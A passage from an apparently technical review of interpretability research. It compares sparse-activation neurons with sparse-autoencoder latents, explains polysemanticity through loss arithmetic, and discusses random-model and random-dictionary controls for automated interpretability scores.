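| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 (0.51–0.61) | 0.13 |
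| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 (0.55–0.65) | 0.21 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 (0.61–0.72) | 0.33 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 (0.82–0.91) | 0.73 |

The equal-loss model predicts text about as well as the sparse one, so better language modelling can't explain the difference between them. But the sparse model has eight times as many neurons, which could let each one specialise more even without TopK. Comparing both with the equal-width model shows that extra width accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.26 difference, and TopK for the other 0.20. The width estimate is uncertain because the intervals for the two dense models overlap.

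However, the rule may raise scores not only by making neurons specialise during training but also by removing weak activations during testing. Scoring the dense models with only their eight most active neurons on each token would show how much removing weak activations contributes. Ordinary Llama neurons scored close to chance with a similar cut-off, so this removal probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, although Llama is a very different model.

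The table contains no latents. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on the sparse model but tested only whether the latents recovered its neurons. At the same width and sparsity as the MLP, a transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with those of the nearest neurons, compared with 0.47 for an SAE trained on the MLP's output. So even when a layer has highly interpretable neurons, a dictionary may learn noticeably different directions.

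They then trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. In one dense neuron, the four largest contributing sparse neurons involved body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this mixing when a network compresses many sparse features into fewer neurons.

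### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

By 2023, Anthropic's researchers had tried training models with sparse activations and given up on the approach. Bricken and colleagues report that they even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but many neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

The reason is the same as in their example of a single neuron and four equally common features, A to D. That example used cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct next token. The table also includes the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers for comparison.

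| | Fires on A only | Fires on A and B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Squared error | ¾ × ⅔ = 0.5 | ½ = 0.5 |

Cross-entropy is lower with the polysemantic neuron, while squared error is the same either way. More generally, suppose the neurons divide n equally common features into groups and the network can tell only which group is present. A group of k features adds (k/n) ln k to the cross-entropy and (k/n)(1 − 1/k) to the squared error. With g groups, the total squared error is 1 − g/n, whatever their sizes. Cross-entropy is lowest when the groups are equal in size, so minimising it pushes the neurons towards dividing the features evenly.

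Bricken and colleagues give this as a reason why sparsity can produce units with a single meaning in a dictionary, which is trained on squared error, even if it fails to in a language model.

The pressure to combine features can be very large when there are too few neurons. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 99 neurons, of which at most one can be active. If each neuron represents one feature, the other 901 features all leave every neuron off, and the cross-entropy is 0.901 × ln 901, or about 6.1. Dividing the features evenly among the 100 possible states lowers it to ln 10, or about 2.3. With 999 neurons, every feature can have its own state and the loss falls to zero, so there is no reason to combine them.

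This may be why Korznikov and colleagues succeeded where Anthropic had not. Their layers are wide, eight neurons can fire together, and children's stories contain far fewer distinct features than web text. They inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. Their accuracy of 0.866 does not refute Bricken and colleagues, who argued only that architectural changes could not make a language model *fully* monosemantic.

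Korznikov and colleagues found that extra width can make up for extra sparsity. Across 35 models, keeping the loss the same while cutting K from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons. If that held for larger models, sparse neurons might not reduce performance much, but the largest model they trained is tiny by current standards.

### Direct comparisons with latents

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tested sparse neurons on web text and also scored latents. A mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP into several smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, so the layer has many neurons but most are inactive for any given token. Their model, MoE-X, sends each token to two of eight experts. It uses ReLU neurons, and its router favours the experts with the fewest active neurons.

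The MoE-X paper plots detection scores for 1,000 units from each model, computed using the procedure of Paulo and colleagues. The neurons of the small MoE-X scored about as high as SAE latents from GPT-2 small, and those of the medium MoE-X scored higher. The paper does not give the average scores.

This is one of the few direct results in which neurons match latents, but the neurons and latents come from different networks, and the medium MoE-X is much larger than the model the latents came from. Isolating the effect of the dictionary would require training an SAE on MoE-X and comparing its latents with the neurons at the same site. The neurons still have a practical advantage because using them involves no reconstruction error, whereas inserting the SAE into GPT-2 small raised its perplexity on OpenWebText from 22.8 to 31.6.

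In a separate experiment on chess games, Yang and colleagues checked units against the known state of the board instead of using written descriptions. For each property of the board, they found the unit that predicted it best, then averaged the F1 scores. Neurons in a wide dense model scored 0.53, while SAE latents from a narrower model of similar total size (counting the SAE) scored 0.45. However, there were 8,192 neurons to choose from and only 4,096 latents, which gave the neurons more chances of a good match. Sparsity alone did not always help. In a dense model of fixed size, replacing the usual GELU activation function with ReLU lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.31.

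*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also links sparsity to interpretability, but at the level of whole experts. Of the paper's three mixture-of-experts models, the one that used the smallest share of its experts, about 6%, had the highest average description score. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish that sparsity was the cause.

Other results still favour latents by a wide margin. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) examines units that are active when a model recalls facts and reports an interpretability score of about 0.6 for latents, roughly four times that of neurons. Combining neurons may be enough to remove this gap. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) decomposes MLP activations into groups of neurons and reports results comparable to those of SAEs. But those groups are learned directions, so the results don't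 show that single neurons are easy to describe.

#### Finding a concept and firing only on that concept

Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparisons help explain why neurons do well on some tests and badly on others. When they looked for the units that best predicted the answer in classification tasks, neurons matched or beat transcoder latents in all eight cases. Gao and colleagues had reported an advantage for latents on a similar test, but only over residual-stream dimensions.

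Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and the latents detected them better than the neurons did. The best neurons still had an average AUROC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. However, the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. A neuron can reliably fire on a phrase and still fire more strongly on many other things, so an explainer that starts from its strongest examples would miss the phrase.

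In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the strongest example contained the right phrase in 20.1% of cases. That is much higher than for the dense models' neurons, but still far lower than for the latents.

Some latents are mainly more selective versions of a neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the latents that closely match a neuron typically fire about a third as often as that neuron. Other latents combine several neurons. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in that layer but no single neuron for the colour. The transcoder has latents that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red.

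## Random dictionaries and untrained models as controls

A latent that fires only on the colour red may reflect a concept the model has learned, or just a regularity in the text that almost any network would pass along. To test for the second possibility, researchers randomise part of the dictionary or the model and repeat the scoring. If the latents still score well, outscoring neurons is not enough to show that a dictionary found the model's own concepts.

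The simplest control replaces the trained dictionary with an untrained, random one and leaves the model unchanged. Paulo and colleagues drew 131,072 random directions of equal length for the encoder, used its transpose as the decoder, and kept the 50 most active latents on each token. On Gemma 2 9B, these latents scored close to chance, far below those of the trained dictionaries. Keeping only the largest activations therefore does not make arbitrary directions easy to describe. Other controls, in which part of the dictionary is still trained, have given very different results.

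### Dictionaries trained on untrained models

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained a new dictionary on its activations. Most of the new latents fired on a single token. The new latents outscored the trained model's latents on the activation test, probably because a description like "the word 'file'" is easy to write and to apply.

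Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this experiment on the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 active on each token. They did this for five variants of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
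- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and the unembedding
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives every occurrence of a token a new random vector

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random latents from each dictionary and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, using AUROC rather than accuracy. The curves for the trained model and the three randomised ones were close together and far from those for the noise control. Detection scores for the trained and randomised models were also similar. At 6.9 billion parameters, the trained model's scores even appeared to decline in the later layers.

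The scores were also insensitive to how well a dictionary reconstructed the model's activations. For Pythia-1B, the researchers trained very small dictionaries with four active latents per token. Their reconstructions were much worse than those of the main dictionaries, but their interpretability scores were similar.

#### How structure survives random layers

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the input, and that random layers preserve it. Suppose an input vector x is a sparse combination of features:

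x = Dz + ε

Here z lists the feature values, most of them zero, the columns of D are the features' directions, and ε is a little noise. A random matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z the same, so a dictionary trained on Wx can still learn latents that follow the original features. If those features are token identities, it will learn latents that fire on particular words.

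Real layers also contain nonlinearities, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random MLPs. The outputs were almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely when the inputs were Gaussian noise as when they had sparse structure. Random layers may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers leave open which effect matters more. The noise control suggests that sparsity created by the layers would not be enough for high scores, because a description can only succeed if the activations are consistently related to the text.

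In the 6.9-billion-parameter model before training, one latent fires on "papers". Another, from a randomised version of the model that kept its embeddings, fires on the token "lat", whether it comes from "latimes", "superlativeness" or the surname Dovlatov. This latent is extremely simple, but the explainer described it almost uselessly as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts.

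To compare the latents' complexity, the researchers measured how widely each one's activation is spread over the vocabulary. If p_t is the share of its total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It was generally lower in the randomised models, whose latents did not become more complex in later layers.

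The relation between entropy and score also differed between the randomised and trained models. In the randomised models, latents that fired on more varied tokens generally had worse descriptions. The trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and were still easy to describe. These are better candidates for learned concepts than latents for single words, but an average score weights both equally.

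#### A change of title and claim

Heap and colleagues softened their conclusions between versions of their paper. In the first, which appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they argued that the similar scores suggest SAEs give limited insight into the computational structure a model has learned. They later retitled it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which attributes the problem to the metrics. In the later text, they limit the finding to "certain conditions" and say it does not show that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models.

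The later claim fits the evidence better, because the entropy results show that the two dictionaries contain different latents despite their similar averages.

### Freezing half of the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the dictionary. (Korznikov was also the first author of the paper on sparse transformers.) They introduced three baselines:

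- The Frozen Decoder fixes the direction that each latent writes at a random value, while the encoder learns as usual.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each of these directions move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8.
- The Frozen Encoder fixes the directions that determine when latents fire, and lets only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

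They trained these and ordinary dictionaries on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. For the interpretability test, they took 200 random latents, excluding dead ones, from each dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 top-activating passages, then used it to classify 50 activating passages of varying activation strength and 50 random inactive ones.

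In the paper's main comparison, the baselines reach an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. Guessing would score 0.5, so on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, these figures become 0.74 and 0.80. The experiment used a single run per dictionary. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two averages of 200 latents is about 0.02, so the 0.03 gap in accuracy is small but probably real.

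The researchers also ran two tests that use no descriptions. In sparse probing, as in the classification test of Gao and colleagues, they measured how well the single best latent identifies a concept. For causal editing, they took a fact such as "Paris is in France" and replaced some of the latent activations on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. These are the results for one design, BatchTopK, which chooses the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens:

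| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline figures for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from different baselines. The Frozen Decoder nearly matches the trained dictionary on probing but falls far behind on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse. So each test has a partly random dictionary that does about as well as the trained one, but no single baseline does so on both.

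Across all the tabulated layers and designs, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so training usually helps, though often only slightly.

#### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known features to test whether dictionaries recover them. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. The dictionaries had the same width and sparsity as the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

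When some features were much more common than others, three of four dictionary designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Nearly all of those recovered were among the most common. At the frequencies the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

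The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. So the low figures are not a general limit on sparse autoencoders. TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, though, because its frozen versions also stayed competitive with the trained one on Gemma. The artificial data contain no text, so this test doesn't measure how easy the latents would be to describe, but it does show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

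### Why the controls disagree

Considering the encoder and decoder separately resolves the apparent contradiction in the results. Detection, fuzzing and similar scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder and threshold determine. The latent's decoder direction has no effect on these scores.

| Control | Model | Encoder | Decoder | Score on activating text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Random | Learned | Learned | Above the trained model's median |
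| Heap and colleagues | Random | Learned | Learned | Similar to the trained model |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Trained | Learned | Mostly random | 0.88, against 0.90 |
| Frozen Encoder | Trained | Random, learned thresholds | Learned | Above 0.7 for about 30% of latents |
| Paulo and colleagues | Trained | Random | Random | Close to chance |

Latents score well in every row with a learned encoder, even if the model or most of the decoder is random. Scores fall sharply when the encoder is random. Korznikov and colleagues describe the Frozen Encoder as producing a modest fraction of highly interpretable latents, but this understates its shortfall. If only 30% of its latents score above 0.7, its average can't exceed 0.79. For the fully trained latents to average 0.90, at least two thirds of them must score above 0.7.

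The Frozen Encoder still seems to score higher than EleutherAI's fully random dictionary. Its learned thresholds may be why, since a suitable threshold can set a direction's activation to zero on text where it is only weakly active. The studies also used different models, explainers and test passages, which could explain the difference too.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than its name suggests, because its latents can still learn a great deal about a feature. Each latent's direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has virtually no chance of being able to line up exactly with a given feature within this limit. But a direction that starts perpendicular to the feature can turn far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions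 in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

The control is still useful, because ordinary training may also leave decoders close to their starting points. In one dictionary, most directions had moved little after 10% of training, although explained variance had reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder mainly learns to select from a large supply of nearly random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this. If they are right, a good description of when a latent fires is little evidence that the model uses its direction.

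### Tests that do separate learned from random structure

Shi, Li and colleagues reviewed these controls in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026). They point out that freezing a decoder leaves the encoder, biases and thresholds free to learn, so the results limit what the scores establish about learned directions but don't show that dictionary learning is ineffective. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their findings a critique of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs.

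Shi and colleagues also describe two tests on which controls do much worse than trained dictionaries. One comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who studied a model trained on the moves of chess games. They knew the true board positions, so they could check latents against those instead of written descriptions. They looked for latents that reliably indicated properties of the board, then used them to reconstruct positions from new games. Dictionaries from the trained model scored up to 0.85, compared with 0.01 for an untrained model.

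A classifier trained on the untrained model's activations could predict castling rights with a score of 0.89, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the game record. A property tests for learned structure only if it can't be predicted from such surface features of the text.

In the other test, Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They checked whether editing only a few latents could change the model's answer in the same way as replacing its activation with one from a different prompt. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. The decoder matters here because it determines what each edit adds to the model's activations.

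Korznikov and colleagues' editing test is easier to pass because it swaps a learned set of latents, with no comparable limit on the set's size. Many imperfect directions could together carry the information that distinguishes Paris from Tokyo, so a good score doesn't show that any single latent represents a country.

Other work from 2026 confirms that whether a random control scores poorly depends on the measure. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained dictionaries for an image model with an untrained dictionary. The untrained dictionary scored much lower on measures that match latents to human-labelled concepts, but higher than the trained ones on another common measure. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a test of a language model's raw dimensions that needs no dictionary. Its results depend on training, since at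 most 11 of 175 concepts were detectable in untrained models.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) compared an SAE's latents with the coordinates of the same activation vector, which it calls neurons, and with random directions, keeping about the same fraction of each active. One test checked whether units fired on passages written to match their names. It failed to separate the three kinds of unit, because the coordinates and random directions fired on almost any text. When the passages matched a different unit's name, the coordinates and random directions still scored 36–66%, compared with 2–4% for the latents. The latents were therefore far more selective, a difference not reflected in the raw scores.

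Some results from a dictionary don't depend on what the dictionary has learned. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses patterns of latent activity to detect whether a model has undergone supervised fine-tuning. The signal was just as strong with a random dictionary, at 16.4 standard deviations from the baseline compared with 15.9 for the trained one. The paper used only one random dictionary, but one is enough to show that this kind of detection doesn't require learned latents.

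### Describable units and units the model uses

Latents from trained models are still easier to describe than neurons, since none of these controls lowers the latents' scores or raises the neurons'. But the controls show that a gap between latents and neurons could exist even in a network that has learned nothing, so the gap alone doesn't show that latents capture what a trained network has learned.

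No one seems to have published a comparison of latents and neurons in an untrained model, but the latents would probably score much higher. A neuron in an untrained MLP responds to a random mixture of its inputs. With a ReLU, it would fire on about half of all tokens, and those tokens would have little in common. A dictionary trained on the same layer could still find latents for individual words, even though the network has learned no concepts. Running the comparison would show how much of the gap between latents and neurons arises without any learning by the model.

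A latent can also be easy to describe without the model using it. The latent for "papers" in an untrained Pythia model has a clear meaning to a reader, but the model can't yet use the word to predict anything sensible. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the top require researchers to change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour, so a high score for predicting when a latent fires can't establish them.

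Bricken and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2023. They wanted a decomposition in which people can interpret both when a feature is active and its downstream effects, and in which the features explain much of the layer's function. Activation-based scores test only the first of these. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description, though they found it suggestive that similar latents appear in separately trained models. The results from untrained models weaken this argument, because two untrained networks could each yield a latent for "papers", and both latents would fire on the same text.

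The model computes with each neuron directly, so a neuron is part of the computation even if nobody can describe it. A latent belongs to an approximation that researchers fitted afterwards, so they need separate evidence that the model uses it as a unit. The editing results on GPT-2 small provide some of that evidence for the task tested, but the description scores don't.

The claim that latents are easier to describe applies best to the typical latent. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of dictionaries and found that the latents that contributed the most activation were systematically harder to interpret and more often had near duplicates. The ten latents that fire most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median dictionary, and over 30% in some dictionaries.
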